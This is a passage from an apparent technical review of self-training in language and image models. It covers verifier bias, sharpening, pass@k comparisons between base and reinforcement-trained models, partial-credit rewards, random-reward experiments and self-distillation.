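These results are consistent with the gains from self-training because developers rarely train on raw outputs. When outputs are verified first, the outcome again depends on the kind of errors the verifier makes. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2025) studied verification in a classification problem. According to Yi and colleagues, that analysis treats synthetic data as labels with independent random errors and finds a sharp transition between complete failure and perfect accuracy. The table's verifier with fresh errors behaves similarly. Accuracy climbs to 100% if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and falls to zero if it accepts them less often. With fixed errors, accuracy can also end up in between.

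Yi and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Ferbach and colleagues, in which repeated selection by a fixed reward drives a model towards the outputs with the highest reward and removes its variety. The formula p × a^t gives the same pattern when one answer has the highest acceptance rate.

### Convergence to the verifier's belief

Yi and colleagues ask what happens when the verifier knows something useful but is slightly wrong. They use linear regression, where an outcome y depends on a list of inputs x:

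y = x·θ* + noise

The true coefficients θ* are unknown. Training starts with an ordinary least-squares fit to real data. In each round, the fitted model generates new outcomes, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model is refit on only the accepted data.

The verifier's knowledge consists of a central belief θ_c and a radius r, and the true coefficients lie within that radius. It accepts a data point if

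|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where σ_c is an allowance for noise. The verifier only says yes or no and never reveals θ_c. Its bias is the distance between θ_c and the truth, and its selectivity is how small r is.

Estimating an average height is the same problem with a single coefficient. Suppose the true average is 170 cm, but the verifier uses an estimate of 168 cm and rejects any height more than 10 cm from it. If the current estimate is 172 cm, the generated heights centre on 172 cm, so rejecting those below 158 cm or above 178 cm removes more tall people than short ones. With plenty of generated data, the accepted heights average 169.2 cm, which reduces the error from 2 cm to 0.8 cm.

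The paper's first theorem covers a single round and splits the error into three parts. The first, random variation in the generated data, shrinks as the sample grows. The second, chance error from the original data, shrinks because the verifier rejects generated data that strays too far from its belief. The third is the verifier's bias, which generating more data does not remove. One round helps if it reduces chance error by more than the bias it adds.

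By the second theorem, each round shrinks the expected distance between the estimate and the verifier's central belief, θ_c, by at least a fixed factor ρ, apart from random variation in the generated data. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the estimate converges to θ_c rather than to the truth. The verifier's selectivity affects only the speed of convergence. In the height example, each round leaves at most 29% of the distance if the verifier has a 10 cm tolerance, and at most 77% if the tolerance is 20 cm.

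For an estimate that starts with a typical error s, and a verifier with a bias d, the result after t rounds is approximately

error² ≈ ρ^(2t) × s² + (1 − ρ^t)² × d²

The first term is what remains of the original chance error, and the second is the bias absorbed so far. The table gives the typical error in centimetres for the verifier that is 2 cm off, with unlimited generated data in every round.

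| People measured at the start | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The estimate of the researcher who measured four people improves a lot, then levels off. With 25 people, the estimate improves at first, but further rounds cancel the gain. With 100 people, the estimate was already better than the verifier's belief, and every round makes it worse.

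Under this formula, the strong form of the claim, that a model improves only if it judges better than it produces, holds in this example in the long run but not for a single round. One round reduces the error as long as the verifier's bias is below about 1.35 times the model's own typical error. A verifier somewhat less accurate than the model can therefore help for a round, because its errors are independent of the model's and the two partly cancel. Over many rounds, the estimate takes on the verifier's full error, so only a verifier more accurate than the starting model produces a lasting gain.

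Yi and colleagues study an outside verifier, but their set-up also suggests what happens in a closed loop. If the verifier's central belief is the model's current estimate, the accepted heights lie symmetrically around that estimate, so the filter doesn't push it up or down. The estimate still drifts, though more slowly than without a filter. A closed loop can do better only if the model's judgement draws on knowledge that its answers don't reflect. A language model may have such knowledge, since it can sometimes recognise a fact that it often fails to recall, but a model that consists of one estimated number has none.

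### From regression to images and text

The researchers first checked the theory in simulations with eight coefficients. With 100 real and 800 generated data points, one round reduced the error when the verifier's bias was small and increased it when the bias was large. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimate moved to the verifier's central belief, and it moved faster when the verifier was more selective.

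Their second experiment used a small image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The verifier was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and the strongest version learned from all 60,000 real images. In each round the researchers kept the 10% of generated images per digit that the verifier rated most real, and retrained the generator on those. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. After 40 rounds the best generator scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images, whereas quality collapsed when no verifier was used.

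The generator never trained on more than 500 real images, so its improvement came from what the verifier had learned from the other images and passed on through accept-or-reject decisions.

The researchers also estimated how much probability the generator gives to real images it had not seen, using a standard loss called the negative ELBO (lower is better). Over 50 rounds, the loss fell for the first 10 to 15 and then rose, ending near 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real images. FID kept improving, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. The verifier favored digits that looked real, and Yi and colleagues think it rejected too many of the kinds that are hard to draw. The generator was apparently converging to the digits the verifier favored, which are sharper and less varied than real ones.

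The language experiment is less informative about imperfect judges. The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, to summarise news articles. In each round, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers retrained it on the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores on test articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while training without the filter brought no clear gain over 15 rounds. The verifier and the test both measured word overlap with human-written summaries, so the verifier had little bias relative to the test. The plateau therefore probably has some other cause, such as the model's size.

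The model also wrote only its single most probable summary of each article. The gap was therefore zero by Song and colleagues' definition, because there were never two summaries of one article to choose between. The filter kept the articles the model had summarised well, and training on those must have improved its summaries of others. This is one of the few cases where the whole gain came from spillover between prompts rather than selection among answers to the same prompt.

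Yi and colleagues acknowledge that linear regression has one true set of coefficients and that language may have no single true model to converge to. The theorems predict exactly what a model converges to only for linear regression. For language models, they give a reason to expect early gains to fade, and the experiments with images support that expectation.

### What reopens a closed gap

New problems restore the variation that a filter needs, because the model's answers to them still differ, but they do not correct a verifier's blind spot. When researchers rewarded a model for agreement among its attempts at a large supply of competition problems, the new questions kept providing a training signal, but the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

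A better verifier can fix the blind spot. In the example where 408 and 308 pass equally often, a verifier that learned to catch the missing carry would restart progress from 67%. Self-trained verification did something like this when it took a generator past its plateau, although only once. But the verifier has to improve before the model stops producing the right answer.

External data can supply answers the model would not have produced. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the answers a model had selected for itself with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. They added the same total amount of outside data on three schedules: all in the first pass, an equal share in each pass, or all in the eighth. The table gives accuracy on the training questions, averaged over the three schedules.

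| Model and problems | Start | Own selections only | With DeepSeek-V3 answers | DeepSeek-V3 itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% | 60.5% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 91.2% |

Outside answers helped on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was far ahead of the trained models, but made no difference or slightly hurt performance on GSM8K, where its lead was less than three points. Results differed by only 0.5 to 2.2 points between schedules, in line with the theory's prediction that the total amount of outside data matters and its timing does not. This means that a model that has stopped improving from its own judgements can still benefit from outside data late in training.

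It is less clear how much outside information is enough. The experiment with DeepSeek-V3 varied when the data arrived but not the amount. Yi and colleagues varied how many real images the verifier was trained on. Verifiers trained on more images produced larger gains, while those trained on few led to an early plateau or a decline. In the experiments with voting on competition problems, answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop, but stopping in time only preserves a gain.

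The height example suggests that no fixed level of verifier accuracy is enough, because a more accurate model needs a more accurate verifier. Measuring 100 people instead of 25 halves the starting error, which also halves the largest bias a verifier can have and still be useful. The image experiments fit this pattern. Filtering clearly improved generators that had started from a few thousand real images or fewer. When the generator had started from all 60,000, the same kind of filtering still prevented collapse but did not improve the generator.

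## Whether self-training adds ability or only reliability

A model trained only on its own outputs receives no new information about the right answers, yet its scores often rise. The data-processing inequality makes the first half of this puzzle precise. Information about the world reaches a model through its training data, and reaches a successor through the text that the model writes. Each stage can lose information but cannot add any:

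information about the right answers in the successor ≤ information about the right answers in the model

The inequality accounts for what a model's parameters determine but not for the work needed to extract it. For example, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97. Writing the factors next to it adds no information, but the next reader doesn't have to search for them.

### Sharpening

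Huang and colleagues argue that self-training does something similar. A language model can quickly compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer is much harder because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 30%. After B, one ending has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding misses this answer because it starts with A.

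Sharpening is training that moves a model towards the answers it already rates highly:

sharpened model's answer to a prompt ≈ the answer with the highest self-reward

The self-reward is any score that the starting model computes without outside help, such as a majority vote or a written grade. The theory uses the simplest case, the log-probability of the whole answer.

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to do this. In the best-of-N version, the model writes N answers to each prompt, a program keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and developers fine-tune the model on the kept answers. The trained model then needs only one attempt to give an answer that used to take N attempts and a comparison. Greedy decoding finds the best answer if its probability is above one half, because each of its tokens then also has a probability above one half when its turn comes.

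The reinforcement-learning version maximises

average self-reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The exact solution is the reweighting formula from the first section. With log-probability as the reward, it becomes

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

If the model that answers 17 × 24 with 408 in 40% of attempts and 308 in 20% spreads the rest evenly over 40 other numbers, squaring the probabilities (β = 1) raises 408 to 78%. On 37 × 48, where the most common answer is wrong, the same step raises the wrong answer to 78%. Sharpening makes a model more accurate only where its most common answers tend to be right.

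### Coverage

A search by sampling can only find answers that turn up in the sample. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

coverage coefficient = average over prompts of 1 / (starting model's probability of its best answer)

This coefficient is roughly the number of attempts needed to see the best answer once. It is 2.5 for an answer with a probability of 40% and a million for a one-in-a-million answer. A few hard prompts can dominate the average across prompts. If 99 prompts have a coefficient of 2 and one has a coefficient of a million, the average is about 10,000.

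They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient. Best-of-N sharpening comes close to that minimum. A reinforcement-learning version that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on coverage, but the proof assumes that the best answer is more probable than its rivals by a fixed margin and that the family of possible models has a helpful structure. The proof therefore provides little evidence about whether exploration works for real language models.

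In the experiments, models wrote 50 answers to each question and a program picked the most probable one. This always beat a single random attempt. On every set of questions, it also beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Most of the gain usually came from the first 10 to 20 answers. The method failed when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, and when the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

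Fine-tuning on the selected answers raised accuracy relative to greedy decoding by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. For Mistral 7B on MATH the gain was 9%, with an uncertainty of almost 6 points. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers trained only the combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run. They still show that training can store the result of a search in the model's weights.

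The theory explains how a model can improve in a closed loop without any new information. It also implies that this improvement stops once the model gives the answers it rates highest.

### Base models with many attempts

Training against an answer key brings in new information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't settle whether it adds ability. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k before and after training. If training only makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, the original model should catch up given enough attempts.

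With enough attempts per problem, the untrained model may solve more problems than the trained one. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on problem A from 30% to 90% but lowers its rate on problem B from 2% to 0.1%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves B only 23% of the time.

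*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and were trained with verifiable rewards. Each model answered each question up to 1,024 times, depending on the benchmark. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

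On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. Of 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and tested it at several stages. They trained it on some of the competition problems in Omni-MATH. The figures are for the Omni-MATH problems they held back and for 500 MATH problems.

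| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Coverage clearly shrank as training continued, but the early loss was small. On MATH, all six reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison had slightly higher coverage than the base model at 256 attempts. The evidence therefore supports the finding that training adds little coverage better than the claim that it always reduces coverage.

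Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base at every number of attempts. Worked solutions give the model far more outside information than right-or-wrong verdicts do.

Guessing also raises scores at large values of k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking one at random would give the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is too few problems to rule out guessing. Guessing is less of a concern in the programming results,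 because a guess almost never passes every test.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and it was right in 23.5% of single attempts. The study concludes that short training mainly brings out existing ability, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

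### Self-training with an exact verifier

The models in these comparisons trained by reinforcement learning on problems that people had written. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, instead used a STaR-style loop in which software makes every problem and checks every answer. The model has to infer a short text-editing program from two examples. If "Zoe Lee" becomes "L" and "Al Roy" becomes "R", for instance, it has to write a program that extracts the last initial. A generator creates the tasks by running random programs on names, dates and similar text. The model's program counts as correct if it also reproduces examples that the model has not seen.

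In each round, the model attempted new tasks and trained on those of its own programs that passed. It never trained on the program that had generated the task, so these rounds used no larger model or human solutions. The starting model was Qwen3-4B after some fine-tuning on the editing language. Strozzi tested it on 200 easy tasks and 200 hard ones. The hard tasks involved some programs longer than any it had trained on.

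Across four training runs, the share of easy tasks solved within eight attempts rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks, the average gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. One run did not improve on easy tasks in the second round. The table compares one run with the starting model.

| Model | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
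|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The starting model was ahead at 64 attempts in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. Strozzi calls this amplification rather than compounding, in which gains would speed up from round to round or take the model beyond what its starting version could reach.

In Song and colleagues' repeated rounds, coverage, measured as pass@k at large k, fell when the model judged its own solutions but not when an answer key filtered them. Strozzi's verifier let no failing program through, and coverage still fell, so a faulty judge cannot be the only cause. Another plausible cause is that most training examples come from tasks the model often solves. Rarely solved tasks would then supply few examples, and their solutions would lose probability as the others gain it.

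The experiment, reported in a single-author preprint, is small, with one 4-billion-parameter model, one artificial task and two rounds of training. Strozzi also notes that a verifier that only confirms programs the model has already written does not encourage the model to explore, so the lack of compounding may be specific to this kind of self-training loop.

### The case for longer training

The main challenge to Yue and colleagues came from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method from Nvidia. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on a broad mix of tasks. They penalised drift from a reference copy of the model but periodically replaced that copy with the current model, so that the model could change further without changing abruptly. As Strozzi summarises the claim, the trained model beat its base at every number of attempts k tested,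 and solved problems that the base model failed at every k, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in training.

Strozzi disputes such evidence because a failure rate of 100% may only reflect too few attempts. For several types of task in the text-editing experiment, the model solved none of three to five examples, but it solved 5% to 38% of the same types in larger samples.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, then tested two ProRL models against their base model with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of these researchers had also worked on ProRL. Out of about 3,400 questions, the newer ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Chance alone would produce some of these differences. If two identical models each solve a question once in n attempts on average, and each gets n attempts,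 there is a 47% chance that only one of them will solve it. But chance differences would balance out between the two models, so the 175 to 48 imbalance points to a real loss.

The gains were not all due to chance either. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics. On three families of puzzles, including graph colouring with 20 points, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On another set of graph-colouring puzzles, it solved 96% in one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28% to the base model's 4% in one attempt, but 30% to the base model's 40% with 1,024.

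Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, offer a reason for the losses and a remedy. When training raises the probability of the answers it has sampled and rewarded, that probability has to come from somewhere, and some of it can come from correct answers that were not in the sample. They split the effect of one training step into a part due to sampled tokens, which never reduces the total probability of correct tokens, and a part due to unsampled ones, which can. The second part depends on terms of the form

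p² × (1 − p)^N

for each token with probability p when the model draws N samples. For a token with a probability of 1%, going from 16 samples to 512 reduces this term by more than 99%.

A ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 answers per prompt improved again when training continued with 512, whereas further training with 16 lowered its mathematics scores. This shows that a plateau in this kind of training can come from its settings, but not that the model can solve problems its base could never solve. The theory covers only a single step and single tokens.

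### From no successes to nearly all

Training with a right-or-wrong reward cannot start on a problem that the model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this by giving partial credit. They used Qwen3-4B, the model that Strozzi's experiment started from, without any earlier fine-tuning on their task.

Their task comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so the model could not have seen solutions in that form. In one family of problems, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. The model solved none of the 100 test problems, despite 128 attempts at each.

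Training made no progress when the model was rewarded only for programs that passed every test. The researchers therefore first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only full passes. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved all 100 test problems.

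Rare successes were enough because training makes so many attempts. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, 768 in total, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a success to reinforce about every 13 steps.

Strozzi's objection to zeros is much weaker here, because the model failed all of its roughly 12,800 attempts across the test set. That rules out, with 95% confidence, an average success rate above about 0.02%. Going from there to success on nearly every attempt is a new ability in any practical sense. The improvement also required more outside information than an ordinary answer key provides, because every test result gave information about a failed program. On a harder family of problems from the same game, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

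Sun, Cao and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls and tested how far the skill carried over. The model solved 60–70% of some problems that combined features it had practised separately, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

The two experiments with Qwen3-4B are compatible. Strozzi's loop trained on the model's own successes, so it could only strengthen abilities the model already had. Partial credit guided training before the model had any successes to copy.

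### What a run of failures can show

No finite number of failures proves that a model cannot solve a problem. A model gives every token a probability above zero, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, every answer of finite length has some chance of appearing unless the sampling rules exclude it. Yue and colleagues similarly concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts.

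Repeated failures give only an upper limit on a model's success rate. If the model fails n times in a row, that rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Failures in a row | Success rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

A problem a model solves once in 100,000 attempts will therefore usually look impossible in all of these tests. If training raises its rate to one in ten, one researcher may report a new ability and another may say the model could already solve the problem. Both descriptions fit the same change in probability. The useful questions are how far the rate rose and how much computation it would have taken to get the answer without training.

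### Reliability in long tasks

In a task with many steps, improvements in reliability at each step multiply. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 97%, it completes the task 54% of the time. The model has not learned any new steps, and the base model would also have finished the task given several million attempts, but at an hour per attempt, even one million would take 114 years of running time.

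Pass@k assumes that something can recognise the correct attempt. A checker can do this for a formal proof or a program with good tests. For a business plan or a research project, picking out the good attempt may be as hard as producing it. If so, we can't find the good answers that a base model gives once in a million attempts, whatever its pass@k.

Reliability on short tasks can also help a model learn longer ones. During training, the model would almost never succeed on the 20-step task, but it would succeed on a five-step version about 3% of the time, which is enough to learn from. Once it has mastered the short version, it can attempt longer ones, as in STaR's addition experiments. Sun, Cao and colleagues found that practice on a related family of puzzles could replace partial credit, but only when the solutions had a similar structure. Practice on a second family of similar difficulty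 did not help.

Losing rare answers matters most when answers are easy to check and one success is enough. A mathematician with a proof checker can run thousands of attempts and discard the failures. For an open problem, a base model that finds a proof once in 5,000 attempts is therefore more useful than a trained model that never finds one, even if the trained model is better at everything else.

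## Improvement without a judge

Sharpening trains a model towards the answers it rates highest, so it still needs a score, even if that score is only the answer's probability. Experiments in which answers are scored randomly or not at all are a harder test of the strong claim that a model improves only if it judges answers better than it produces them.

### Training on unfiltered answers

Software that samples tokens from a model usually adjusts the probabilities first. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Truncation drops unlikely tokens, for example all but the 20 most probable.

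Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had six models each write one solution to about 10,000 competitive programming problems. For most models they sampled with truncation and a higher temperature than usual. They ran no tests, discarded only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned each model on its remaining solutions. The table gives results on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from early 2025.

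| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

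The researchers also searched for good temperatures on this benchmark, so favourable settings may account for some of the largest gains. On 374 older problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct still gained 8.5 points, but the Llama model gained only 0.8.

If the model had trained on samples drawn at temperature 1 without truncation, the average update would have been zero, because the data would already follow the model's own distribution. The training signal comes from the higher temperature and the truncation. Some positions in a program allow only one right continuation, such as a particular variable name, and there truncation removes a tail of wrong tokens. In the researchers' toy simulation, training raised the probability of the right token at such a position from 75% to 94.8%, which raises the chance of getting three in a row right, when sampling without truncation, from 42% to 85%. Other positions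 allow several good continuations, such as a choice of algorithm. Several tokens survive truncation there, and the higher temperature makes their probabilities more even.

Adjusting the sampling temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct did not produce the same gain. Its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature tested.

They then sampled training data at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and some that began well turned into a jumble of languages. Training on them still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%, so correct programs in the training data can't be the main source of the gain. The researchers' theory doesn't fully explain the gain either. It implies that a model that learned this data perfectly would behave like the original at a higher temperature. Unless the original does much better at temperatures beyond those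 in the sweep, some of the gain must come from learning the data imperfectly.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues ran a similar test with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers at random instead of using a verifier. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, a contest newer than the model.

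A coin-toss reward doesn't depend on the answer, so every answer's expected advantage in GRPO is zero. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why accuracy rose anyway.

One explanation is a bias in GRPO. The method limits how far an update can move a token's probability, for example to 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, GRPO ignores rewards that would raise it further but still applies penalties that lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, GRPO ignores further penalties but still applies rewards. Random rewards therefore tend to push tokens back towards their old probabilities. But a token that starts at 90% can never rise by 20%, so the bias can only push it up. Shao and colleagues suggest that this strengthens habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Accuracy would rise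 only if that habit correlates with correct answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It finds the bias too small to matter and reports gains in other model families. It argues that random rewards do less harm to more accurate models because those models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8%. On a test set that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

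Leaked test problems cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of OLMo 2 7B on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version was saved at the end of general pre-training, and the other shortly after the developers had switched to a more selective mix of data. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. The gain therefore depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the quality of the answers it trains on.

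The prompt matters too. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

However, random rewards are an unreliable way to train. In the experiment with identical answers, the best of 16 runs raised the later version from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain across those runs was 4.5 points, and identifying the best run requires an answer key. Across twelve versions of the model from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three of them. Correct rewards gave the version from the end of general pre-training an average gain of 79.5 points. Mao and colleagues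 acknowledge that random rewards may only make a model more reliable at producing answers it could already give.

### Gains from the answer format

A benchmark's grading program may mark a correct answer wrong because it can't find the answer in the text. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems but puts only 70% of its answers in the required format, so it scores 42%. If the format depends on a single token, fine-tuning on unfiltered answers sampled at temperature 0.5 raises the share in that format to 84%. The score rises to 51%, although the model solves no more problems.

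Song and colleagues separate this effect from the generation–verification gap. The gain from a round splits into two parts:

J(new model) − J(old model) = gap + (J(new model) − J(filtered answers))

Without a filter, the gap is zero, so all of the gain is in the second part, where Song and colleagues' experiments showed only the effect of format.

Prompt format probably explains some of the gain from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's base models score much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, and concluded that this probably makes their accuracy at the start of training look too low. Some of the later rise would then be the models recovering accuracy they already had without the template.

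Better formatting is a less likely explanation for most of Zhang and colleagues' gains. Before training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 84.5% on easy problems, so at most 15.5% of those answers failed because of their format. If the same share failed on hard problems, fixing the format would raise the score there from 18.3% to at most 21.7%, but training raised it to 33.6%. That limit would be too low if format errors were much more common on hard problems. In one case, training made the format worse. The Llama model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 4.7% to 0.3% because it often wrote a block of code instead of a final number.

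### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

Self-distillation with privileged information teaches a model to answer questions in much the same way as self-trained verification teaches a verifier to judge answers. The model first answers a question without help, as the student. Training then moves its probabilities at each token towards those of a teacher, a frozen copy of the model that has also seen extra information, such as a worked solution.

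If the student starts to write that 17 × 20 is 330, a teacher with the correct working in its prompt should give 340 a higher probability. The teacher has the same parameters as the student, so any advantage comes from the extra information, not from greater skill as a judge.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, tested two versions of this method. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher receives one of the model's own successful attempts and any error messages. SDPO's developers had reported better results than GRPO on LiveCodeBench, but they had trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues held out half of the problems for testing. On those, GRPO raised the accuracy of three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points. On the training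 problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 23 points. In a similar test on science questions, SDPO matched GRPO on average in the training subject but lowered accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points.

The other method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), gives the teacher a reference solution to a mathematics problem. The teacher also uses Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student does not. The experiments varied both advantages to separate their effects. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems with thinking switched off. Before training, this accuracy was 19.3%.

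| What the teacher saw | Thinking teacher | Non-thinking teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The gain came from the thinking mode, and the solution contributed nothing. After training, the student often reasoned at length even with thinking switched off, a pattern that *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) calls "reasoning arbitrage". The model already scored 63.1% with thinking switched on, so the training mainly transferred an existing ability to the non-thinking mode.

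Other work has found different failures. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) lists weak or purely stylistic changes, and bias caused by the added context. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a study in which privileged information reduced the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms, because the student learned to skip reasoning that a teacher with the solution doesn't need. According to the paper, information is riskier the more of the solution it reveals. Adhinarta and colleagues tested only two methods on two model families, and newer versions may avoid some of these problems.

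### Is this judging in disguise?

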